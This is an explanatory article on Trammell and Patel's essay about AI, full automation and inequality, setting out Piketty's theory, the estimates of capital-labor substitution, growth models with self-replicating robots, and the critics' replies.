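# "Capital in the 22nd Century" by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel: the argument and the replies

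## The essay and the economic ideas it uses

*Capital in the 22nd Century* is an essay on artificial intelligence and inequality by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It appeared in Trammell's online newsletter on 29 December 2025, under the line "Piketty was wrong about the past. He's probably right about the future." The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate among fewer and fewer people.

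Trammell and Patel note that machines have so far needed people to operate them, so when the rich accumulate capital, they push wages up and the return on their own wealth down. This has kept inequality from reinforcing itself. They argue that AI and robots will probably end that effect. Once machines can do all the work, almost all income will go to whoever owns the machines. The owners who start out richest, save most and invest for the longest term will hold a growing share of all wealth, until "approximately everything" belongs to them or their heirs. They see a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, as essentially the only way to prevent that.

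Trammell took his doctorate at Oxford and studies the economics of full automation at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He is also a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Patel hosts an interview podcast. He put the thesis more vividly when he shared the essay with his readers, describing the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies". Many people who replied to the essay discussed this image.

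Trammell and Patel kept editing the essay in January 2026. On the 3rd they added a note for economists about taxing consumption. On the 6th they corrected a figure for American wealth inequality, because the bank report behind the old one had gone offline and Trammell suspected it contained an error. On the 8th they added a survey of AI researchers. Most of the argument depends on the term "full automation", but they did not add an explicit definition of it until the 9th, after the first week's replies had been written.

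### Piketty's claim and the terms it needs

Piketty claimed that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a shock, such as a large war or a spendthrift heir, resets it. He argued that this happens because the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor do and earn higher returns on their savings. His best-known evidence for the higher returns is that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. He explained this pattern by arguing that large funds can hire better managers and get into a wider range of investments.

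Small differences of this kind compound. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 6 percent a year and reinvests all its returns, while another has $100,000, earns 3 percent and reinvests half. The first fortune starts at 100 times the size of the second and grows to about 367 times its size after thirty years.

That explanation is about wealth, and it applies to income only if wealth brings in a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which has almost no effect on inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. The argument therefore requires a measure of the share of all income that comes from capital.

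Capital here means everything productive besides human labor. In a barber shop, the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's work is labor. Software and robots are also capital, so if a robot replaced the barber, the whole price of a haircut would go to capital. If the shop has $100,000 a year to divide and pays $60,000 in wages and $40,000 to the owners of the premises and equipment, its labor share is 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. National shares are calculated the same way for a whole country, and always add up to 100 percent.

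The capital share in the developed world has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. Keynes called its stability surprising in 1939. Trammell and Patel note that it was recently 44 percent for American businesses outside farming, but whether labor's share has fallen is disputed. In June 2026 Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago. Imas cited work suggesting that the apparent fall in labor's share comes from changes in accounting and disappears when the accounting method is held constant.

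The return on capital depends on how much capital already exists. Economists call the extra output from one more unit the marginal product of capital, and it should roughly equal the interest rate. Suppose a first $1,000 tool lets a carpenter produce $200 more a year, a second adds $100, and a third adds $50, ignoring wear. Nobody will pay more than $50 a year to use the third tool, and since the tools are interchangeable, no owner can charge more for the first two either. The interest rate is therefore 5 percent. Adding the third tool has lowered the rate from 10 percent and the owners' total income from $200 to $150, while the carpenter now keeps $200 of the extra output instead of $100. Trammell and Patel disagree with Piketty about whether whole economies behave like this workshop.

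The last term is the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality. It is the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random (allowing the same person twice), divided by twice the average income. It is 0 when all incomes are equal, 0.9 when one person in ten has everything, and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

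In a ten-person economy where everyone earns the same wage and one person owns all the capital, the Gini coefficient for income is 0.9 times the capital share. If the capital share rises from 40 to 100 percent, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.9, even though ownership has not changed. Most of the alarm in the essay comes from this effect. Capital has been distributed more unequally than income in every time and place on record, so a rising capital share would make incomes more unequal.

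### What "full automation" means

Trammell and Patel use the phrase to mean that it is technologically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Labor would then no longer be necessary for producing the things people value. This doesn't imply a world without jobs, as the phrase might suggest. People might still work, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages "may even be very high".

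Wages can be high even as labor's share of income falls toward zero, because the share is measured relative to total income. If total income grew a thousandfold while labor's share fell from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, workers as a group would earn ten times what they earn now.

The clause about close substitutes is important because some work, such as playing a live concert, seems human by nature. For such work, the definition requires a machine-made alternative, not a robot performer. The alternative must be close enough that people don't rapidly shift their spending toward live musicians as the machine-made kind becomes plentiful. Whether they do depends on their preferences as well as on engineering, so no advance in robotics can guarantee that the requirement is met.

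Trammell told Patel in June that in one sense nothing has been completely automated yet, because people still work further up every supply chain. When the whole chain is counted, capital's share in American computers and electronics is steady at about 50 percent.

Trammell and Patel say they make no claim about when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever work a person can) will arrive, or how long growth will last afterwards. They ask what follows if one accepts Piketty's model of inequality and believes AI will eventually produce an economy in which capital drives growth. The essay is less neutral in places. They write that such a world is "likely coming soon" if forecasters and AI developers are right. They later added a note to that sentence citing a survey with a median date just after 2100 and a 25 percent chance by 2058, which few readers would call soon.

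### How old the survey is, and what has happened since

The survey is not a very reliable guide in any case. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, between 5 and 24 October 2023. Only 774 of them were asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116. Another 1,714 were asked the same about every *task*, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047.

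An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced very different dates, 2164 and 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI.

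The wording also fits the essay imperfectly. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Machines could meet that standard while customers kept paying for human company, and the condition about close substitutes would then fail.

Experts also disagree about the survey's narrower milestones. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.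 The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 17 years to be able to wire a new house, and progress in mathematics is no evidence about when it will be able to do that.

Newer forecasts give earlier dates, but for a narrower set of tasks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters" (practiced forecasters with strong records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the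 superforecasters' median was 2047. The definition excludes physical work, so full automation in Trammell and Patel's sense would presumably come later.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to finish with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the poll had closed, so even these forecasters may be underestimating the pace of progress.

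People inside the AI companies expect more, and sooner. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers generally. The staff know the technology better, but their own jobs may be unusually easy for AI to do, and they have an interest in its success.

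AI's effect on the labor market is much less visible. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3 percent reported losing a job to AI, while 6 percent had found a role that AI created. The poll misses anyone who lost a job and is still looking, so 3 percent is probably too low. But the true figure would have to be far higher to look like the start of full automation.

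Evidence from late 2026 makes 2116 look too late a date for the automation of desk work, but it has little bearing on plumbing. The date matters less than it seems to for most of Trammell and Patel's argument, because their reasoning is conditional.

### The chain of claims

In *Dos Capital*, published in January 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed the argument's assumptions, including several unstated ones. People must remain the main owners of capital and still be able to make sensible decisions about it when machines are smarter than they are, and the law must continue to respect property at any scale. If all of this is granted, Mowshowitz wrote, the conclusion is "basic math". Nearly all the disputes are therefore about premises. The argument fails if capital's share does not rise, whereas if people lose their capital to AIs, the arithmetic still holds and only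 the owners change.

1. Capital and labor have complemented each other until now, so saving by the rich has not by itself raised capital's share. Piketty holds the opposite.
2. AI and robots will sooner or later make full automation possible. Imas questions the part about close substitutes, since buyers may pay extra for a human's involvement.
3. Capital's share of income will then rise toward one. The economists Brian Albrecht and Tyler Cowen answer with standard economic models, and Trammell himself said in June 2026 that it "could go either way".
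4. The richest will outgrow the rest, because they save more and can buy into private firms closed to ordinary investors. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might narrow the gap in returns by making small savings easier to pool.
5. Inheritance and trusts will preserve the resulting fortunes, and poor countries will stop catching up. Mowshowitz doubts the first half, on the ground that the very rich may no longer die.
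6. People will keep their capital and their control of the state. This link has drawn the most fire: from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and Mowshowitz.
7. Extreme inequality would be bad even if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz disagrees, so long as the political order is stable.
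8. A progressive tax on capital is the remedy. The economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead, Cowen would tax things like health spending and desirable homes, and the investor Garry Tan prefers open markets to redistribution.
9. Such a tax needs international agreement, because capital can move abroad. Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could impose one on Earth if they wanted to.

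## Why saving by the rich has not raised capital's share in the past

The argument's first claim is about history, and Trammell and Patel point out that the more mistaken Piketty was about earlier centuries, the bigger the change will be when machines can replace people. In their account of the past, the whole economy worked like the carpenter's workshop, where each extra tool added less than the last. When a rich family buys more hammers, it lowers what every other owner can charge for one and raises what workers can ask for their time.

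Whether the owners as a group gain or lose depends on how fast the price falls as supply grows. Trammell and Patel explain this with wells in a desert. Suppose ten people own one well each, and each sells 100 barrels of water a day at $10 each, for a total of $10,000. One of them digs a second well. People need the first barrels badly and the later ones much less, so the price drops to $8.26. The digger now takes in $1,653 instead of $1,000, while the other nine fall to $826 each, and the ten together earn about $9,090. Digging paid off for him, so the rest do the same. By the time all ten have a second well, the price is $2.50 and they earn $5,000 together, half of what they began with, and the benefit has gone to the people who drink the water.

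If people kept finding new uses for water, doubling the supply might lower the price only to $7, and the owners would take in $14,000. Trammell and Patel think that capital has behaved like drinking water in the past, and that Piketty's theory holds only if capital behaves like water with endless uses.

### The production function and capital's share

Economists summarize the difference in one number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise 10 percent and firms respond by using 5 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, σ is 2. Economists call capital and labor "gross complements" when σ is below one and "gross substitutes" when it is above one.

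The usual way to build this number into a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × K^(1 − 1/σ) + (1 − a) × L^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly one, the production function becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is the weight of capital in production. Economists call this function Cobb-Douglas.

Capital's share follows in two steps. One more unit of capital adds a × (Y/K)^(1/σ) to output, and under competition that is also what its owner earns. Multiplying by the amount of capital and dividing by total output gives

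capital share = a × (K/Y)^(1 − 1/σ)

The same steps give labor's share, and dividing one by the other gives

capital share ÷ labor share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

More capital per worker lowers capital's share when σ is below one, because the exponent is negative, and raises it when σ is above one, because the exponent is positive. When σ is exactly one, the exponent is zero and more capital leaves the share unchanged.

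Suppose capital's weight is 0.4 and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so capital's share is 40 percent. Capital per worker then rises sixteenfold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output per worker | Return on each unit of capital | Wage | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 1 percent of its old level | 2.6 times as high | 4 percent |
| 1 | 3.0 times as high | 19 percent of its old level | 3.0 times as high | 40 percent |
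| 2 | 4.8 times as high | 55 percent of its old level | 2.2 times as high | 73 percent |

Wages rise in every row, even where capital's share rises to 73 percent. The owners' income varies far more. At an elasticity of 0.5, they have sixteen times as many machines, but each earns a hundredth of what it did, so their total income falls by 84 percent. At an elasticity of 2, their total income rises almost ninefold.

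More saving reduces the owners' combined income, as happened with the wells, only if the elasticity is below labor's share, not merely below one. At an elasticity of 0.7 and a labor share of 60 percent, more saving still raises the owners' total income, but more slowly than it raises wages. Labor's share therefore grows, and once it passes 70 percent, further saving reduces the owners' total income. This is presumably why Trammell and Patel say in a note that the loss comes "at least eventually".

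### How technology kept the share steady

Capital per worker has grown enormously in rich countries. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no change in technology, that growth should have reduced capital's share to almost zero, but the share stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

The usual explanation is that technology has let each worker do more. In the formula, labor-saving technology multiplies L, so a worker who can do the work of sixteen counts as sixteen. If capital and this "effective" labor both grow sixteenfold, the ratio between them doesn't change and capital's share stays at 40 percent. Trammell and Patel compare the two to left and right shoes, spending on which has also stayed proportional.

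Two forces can keep capital and effective labor growing together. One is saving. When technology raises effective labor faster than capital grows, capital becomes scarce, so its return rises and people invest until it catches up. The other is the direction of invention. Making a factor of production 1 percent more efficient raises output by roughly 1 percent times that factor's share of income. If capital is plentiful and the elasticity of substitution is below one, labor takes most of the income, so inventors gain most by making labor more efficient, which raises capital's share again. If the elasticity were above one, plentiful capital would take most of the income, so inventors would gain most by making capital more efficient, and its share would keep rising.

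Trammell and Patel imagine a hundred workers and a thousand robots that can do the same work. Making the robots 1 percent better is then worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. But inventors have mostly saved labor instead. Trammell and Patel, citing a 2003 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, take this as a strong sign that labor has been the bottleneck.

This argument is better than their simpler one, that on Piketty's view the steady capital share would be a coincidence. If the elasticity were only a little above one, saving could still keep capital growing as fast as effective labor, and the share would be steady on Piketty's view too. He would have more trouble explaining why inventors kept working to make labor more productive. The share also may not have been steady, since 20 to 40 percent is a wide range. The economist Robert Solow suggested in 1958 that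 its steadiness "may be an optical illusion", as quoted in Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

Trammell and Patel also argue that if labor had not been a bottleneck, saving alone could have kept economies growing, and each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. This is strong evidence against a high elasticity but weaker evidence against one of, say, 1.3, because the return on capital might still fall too low at that level for saving alone to sustain growth.

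### What the estimates show

The elasticity is hard to measure directly. If capital and its share of income both rise, capital and labor may be easy to substitute for each other, or they may be complements at a time when new technology happens to favor capital. The economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and returns over time cannot distinguish these cases on their own. Researchers also need changes in wages or capital costs that are unrelated to technology.

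Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, found such changes in wages across different parts of the United States. They used census records to compare how much capital manufacturing plants used where labor was cheap and where it was expensive. Because local wages might reflect local technology, Oberfield and Raval isolated the part of the wage differences that came from other causes. One was climate, because people will accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The others were two measures of how national trends affected the industries in each area. They estimated an elasticity within a plant of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

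A whole economy can substitute more easily than any single plant. When wages rise, plants that use little labor can undercut the others and win customers from them, so the economy shifts toward capital even if no plant changes its methods. Oberfield and Raval showed, in the simplest version of their model, that

economy-wide elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand

χ (chi) runs from zero, when all plants use the same mix of capital and labor, to one, when every plant uses only capital or only labor. With invented values of 0.4 for the plant elasticity, 3 for the elasticity of demand and 0.07 for χ, the result is about 0.58. They estimated that the elasticity for American manufacturing as a whole was 0.5 to 0.7 and had fallen slightly between 1972 and 2007.

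This is probably the most convincing estimate, because its design deals with the problem that Diamond and his colleagues identified. But it covers only manufacturing, and it mostly measures how firms choose among existing techniques. When Oberfield and Raval also allowed higher wages to change the available technology, the elasticity could lie anywhere between their main estimate and one.

Surveys of the whole literature reach similar results. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected a value of one throughout. They found that estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technological change. In the sixteenfold example,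 capital's share would fall to about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.45, but only to 31 percent at 0.87.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues got a lower figure in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, using 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate was 0.9, but it dropped to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias (some results get published more easily than others), comparisons between countries, and methods that ignore how firms decide how much capital to use.

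Some estimates of the elasticity are above one. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated 1.25 in 2014, based on how changes in the price of capital goods had differed between countries. *Trends in Factor Shares* (2017) describes their dataset, which covers many countries and industries and shows a global decline in labor's share. They argued that equipment had become cheaper and firms had bought more of it in place of workers. With an elasticity of 1.25, a sixteenfold rise in capital per worker would raise capital's share from 40 to 54 percent.

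Their estimate comes from comparing countries, one of the methods that Gechert and colleagues found to push results upward. Not all such comparisons support Piketty. Trammell and Patel, citing a 2003 paper by Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul, say that among countries with the most advanced technology of their time, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

On balance, the evidence therefore supports Trammell and Patel. Albrecht (2026), a sharp critic of their argument, agrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below one, and says that accumulation has been self-correcting for that reason. He also finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier. These estimates all come from economies in which machines needed people to run them, so they cannot be used to predict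 what the elasticity will be when machines do not.

### Piketty's evidence from Britain and France

Many readers know Piketty's book for the formula r > g, meaning that the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. The formula has little to do with capital's share, as the algebra in Muendler's *Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) shows. Capital's share equals r multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output, so it rises only if that ratio grows by more, in proportion, than r falls, whatever the gap between r and g. Piketty uses r > g to explain how concentrated wealth becomes. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he says that wealth inequality in his models settles at a finite level, which rises steeply as the gap between r and g widens. Trammell and Patel attribute a stronger claim to him, that inequality increases indefinitely.

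He argues for an elasticity above one by comparing the capital-output ratio with capital's share. In the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If capital and labor were complements, that scarcity should have raised capital's share, but the share dipped.

Suppose a country has capital worth six years of output, earning 6 percent a year, so that capital's share is 36 percent. Capital then falls to three years of output, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, capital's share should double to 72 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, the share should drop to about 29 percent, which is much closer to the pattern Piketty found. Labor-saving technology cannot explain the difference, because output already includes its effect. Piketty's own estimates of the elasticity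 ran from 1.3 to 1.6.

Trammell and Patel call the dip his only evidence, which is a little unfair, since he also points out that the ratio and the share have risen together in recent decades. They offer several ways to explain the dip without giving up complementarity:

- The wars destroyed machines that workers still knew how to use. Each new machine filled a gap and was about as useful as the one before it, so capital could grow for a time without losing value. That would have ended once workers were fully equipped again.
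- Britain and France regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, as Piketty himself stresses, which could have held down its income.
- People's spending may have moved toward goods that take less capital to make.

The most damaging reply comes from the economist Matthew Rognlie, whose 2014 critique of Piketty Trammell and Patel cite. Rognlie made three adjustments. He subtracted depreciation, because income that only replaces worn-out capital makes nobody richer. He corrected for changes in the price of capital goods, because a doubling of house prices doubles the measured value of housing without adding any houses. He also excluded housing, because a house provides shelter with hardly any labor, so housing is not evidence of whether machines need workers. After these adjustments, the capital stock and capital's share in Britain and France moved in opposite directions during the 20th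 century, as expected if capital and labor are complements.

Piketty has largely moved away from the claim about elasticity. In the 2016 essay he wrote that only an elasticity somewhat above one can explain the pattern in a standard model with a single good and perfect competition, but that this is "not my favored interpretation of the evidence". He preferred an account with several sectors, in which property prices, rent control and workers' bargaining power explain much of the pattern. He noted that the important capital-intensive sectors were still traditional ones such as real estate and energy, and added, "Maybe robots and high capital-labor substitution will be important in the future."

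The historical disagreement is smaller than the essay's subtitle suggests. Piketty and Rognlie both give housing a large role. Piketty can still be right that capital's share rose after the middle of the twentieth century, and that politics and property prices contributed much to the rise. But neither cause would make saving by the rich raise capital's share automatically.

### Whether labor's share is falling now

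Labor's recorded share of the output of American businesses outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026, *Productivity and Costs*). The share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*), then fell by one percentage point over the next two quarters.

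Pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, a broader measure, have also fallen. According to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The other half has not all gone to investors, as the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, points out in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*. That half includes depreciation, the rent that statisticians imagine homeowners paying to themselves, and the earnings of people who run their own businesses, which are partly pay for their work. The think tank calculates that capital would receive only 24 cents of each dollar of gross income even if all those business earnings counted as a return on investment. Subtracting depreciation is reasonable when the question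 is how much richer the owners become. Leaving out homeowners' rent is harder to justify here, because Trammell and Patel's definition of capital includes houses.

A deeper dispute concerns software and research, which American statisticians used to treat as everyday business expenses and now treat as investment. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Labor's share is 60 percent under the old rules. Under the new ones, the software counts as another $10 of output, all of which goes to the firm's owners, so labor's share is $60 out of $110, or about 55 percent, even though nobody's pay has changed. As firms devote more of their effort to software and research, labor's recorded share keeps falling.

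Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, examined about 70 years of American data and found that this treatment explains the entire decline in labor's share. Imas made a similar point to Patel in June, probably thinking of Atkeson (2020), *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share*, which examines how different ways of measuring such investment affect the result.

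Other economists think the fall in labor's share is real. *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products* contradicts Koh and colleagues in its title. Marginal Revolution's *Has the Labor Share Declined?* (2019) quotes David Autor and four co-authors, who list the main measurement problems and still see "a general consensus that the fall is real and significant". Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, documents a continuing decline in the United States, in other countries and in various industries. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, thinks it significant that the share has recently fallen despite low unemployment, which usually helps workers bargain for more.

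Koh and colleagues may well be right about much of the decline up to the 2010s, but their 2019 paper cannot explain a drop in 2026. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One year of figures is too little to establish a trend, and these figures do not show whether AI contributed to the gap.

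The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that shareholders are not collecting the difference. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), it calculates that the dividends and interest paid by private companies rose 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while the income of households and government rose 72 percent. Companies kept most of the growth in profits to reinvest. But retained profits belong to the shareholders, so a company that reinvests them is saving on its owners' behalf, which is how capital accumulates.

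Even if labor's share has really fallen, Piketty's original mechanism would not explain it. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below one, faster accumulation by the rich should have raised labor's share. Oberfield and Raval tested this for American manufacturing, where labor's share has fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. They attribute the fall to changes in technology and other forces that reduced firms' demand for labor relative to capital. These forces alone would have cut labor's share by 20 points between 1970 and 2010, but wages rose relative to the cost of capital, which offset part of the fall.

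## How full automation could drive labor's share toward zero

Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to end machines' dependence on people, so that robots could run the mines, chip plants and workshops that produce more robots. They write of "self-replicating robot factories", though they allow that the replication may happen across long supply chains and never at a single site.

In the carpenter's workshop, the third tool added less than the first because the carpenter had only two hands. A robot has its own hands, so the third robot can add about as much as the first. The return on capital may still fall as capital accumulates, but it no longer has to fall toward zero.

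The robots must also build new robots faster than the existing ones wear out. Suppose a tenth of all robots wear out each year. If it takes twelve years of robot work to make a new one, the stock shrinks, however capable the robots are. If it takes five years, the stock can grow by about 10 percent a year. Much of the dispute over this part of the argument is about whether robots would build replacements fast enough for the stock to grow, and for how long.

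### Growth from saving alone

The production function with constant elasticity of substitution covers this case. When σ is below one, output is zero without labor, however much capital there is. When σ is above one, setting labor to zero leaves

Y = a^(σ/(σ − 1)) × K

so output is proportional to capital. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula Y = A × K, where A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. With capital's weight at 0.4 and an elasticity of 2, A is 0.4 squared, or 0.16.

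An economy that still has workers approaches this limit as capital accumulates. In the same example,

return on capital = 0.16 + 0.24 ÷ √(capital per worker)

The return is 40 percent when each worker has one unit of capital, 22 percent at sixteen units and 18.4 percent at a hundred. It never falls below 16 percent.

Saving alone can then keep the economy growing. If people save a share s of output, and a share δ (delta) of capital wears out each year, capital in an AK economy grows at the rate s × A − δ. If A is 16 percent, people save half of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 3 percent a year with no new technology. If an invention tripled A, growth would rise to 19 percent and stay there.

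How quickly labor's share falls toward zero depends on how fast capital grows. In the example, labor's share reaches 1 percent when capital per worker is about 22,000 times its starting level, which takes a little over 14 doublings. That is roughly 350 years if capital doubles every 24 years, or 14 years if it doubles every year. By then, output per worker has risen 3,600-fold and wages have risen 60-fold.

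### What the growth models agree on

Trammell had already surveyed models of such economies with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025). One robust result was that growth accelerates dramatically and labor's share falls toward zero once capital becomes a gross substitute for labor in production. They found the effect of automating only research much less certain, and the effect on wages "deeply uncertain".

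Their simplest model has machines and people doing exactly the same work:

Y = A × K + B × L

Suppose machines can build more machines. If machines and workers each produce $100 billion of output, labor's share is 50 percent. If the machines then multiply until they produce $9.9 trillion, while the workers' output stays the same, labor's share falls to 1 percent.

Inventors then usually gain more by improving machines than by improving labor, so A rises and growth keeps accelerating. People might save less as they grow richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that this would stop the acceleration only if people also became less and less willing, without limit, to trade consumption now for consumption later.

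Full automation does not require cheap robots either, in their account. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $3 million, and capital's weight in production is 0.4. As long as equipment is scarce, another $3 million of it adds more to output than the robot would. But ordinary growth gives each worker more equipment and makes each worker's time more valuable. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors start building the robots once equipment per worker passes $2 million. From then on, people and capital are interchangeable at the margin, and labor's share begins to fall toward zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this will probably happen at some point, even if nothing in current economic data suggests it is close.

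They also consider land and other natural resources, whose supply is fixed. If production depends on these as heavily as it has depended on labor, growth eventually stops and nearly all income goes to their owners, not to workers. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is far off, because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. In a milder version, where the resource share stays at 5 percent, automation raises accumulated capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and labor's share still goes to zero.

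They found one exception, in which machines might build machines without people while consumer goods were still produced according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, with an elasticity of exactly one. Consumption could then grow very fast while labor's share of it stayed constant. At any elasticity above one, labor's share would fall.

This agreement depends on capital becoming a gross substitute for labor and on A not being very low. Most of the models start from these two assumptions. Albrecht questions whether A would be high enough.

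### Albrecht's hurdle

Albrecht doubts that capital's share would approach 100 percent, even if AI raises it. He analyzes capital with supply and demand. Firms pay less for each unit of capital as it becomes plentiful. Savers supply capital only if the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he thinks must be 3 to 5 percent a year. People keep accumulating capital until its return falls to this total, called the hurdle rate.

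Albrecht describes three scenarios:

- In Scenario A, which matches history, capital and labor are complements. The return falls steeply and soon reaches the hurdle, and capital's share stays around 30 to 40 percent.
- In Scenario B, a transition, machines replace workers easily. The return falls more slowly but still reaches the hurdle, so capital's share might settle at 50, 60 or 70 percent.
- In Scenario C, the zero-labor endpoint, the return stays above the hurdle however much capital exists. Capital grows without limit and labor's share falls toward zero.

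Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to Scenario C without discussing Scenario B, where the economy might spend a long time even if it is heading for C. He also thinks that "robots building robots" could mean several things. Machines might need fewer people to run them, require smaller amounts of scarce materials and energy, be cheaper to build and install, or be easier to move to wherever they earn most. All of these make endless accumulation more likely, but he wants to know whether they are strong enough to keep the return above the hurdle forever.

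Rapid progress might also raise the hurdle. An AI chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge hardware could lose 5 percent of its value a year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent to obsolescence. With total depreciation of 30 percent and 3 percent for waiting, the hurdle would be 33 percent. Trammell and Patel give a similar figure, contrasting the old rule of thumb that capital depreciates by 5 to 10 percent a year with a 2020 paper by Ostrouchov and colleagues that found 30 percent for GPUs, the chips used for most AI work.

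Albrecht therefore calls a zero labor share a "knife-edge", and notes that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached basically the same conclusion. Krier also raises a broader concern, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that predictions about the distant future rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. He compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging several things together to be more likely than one of them alone. If a forecast depends on five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent.

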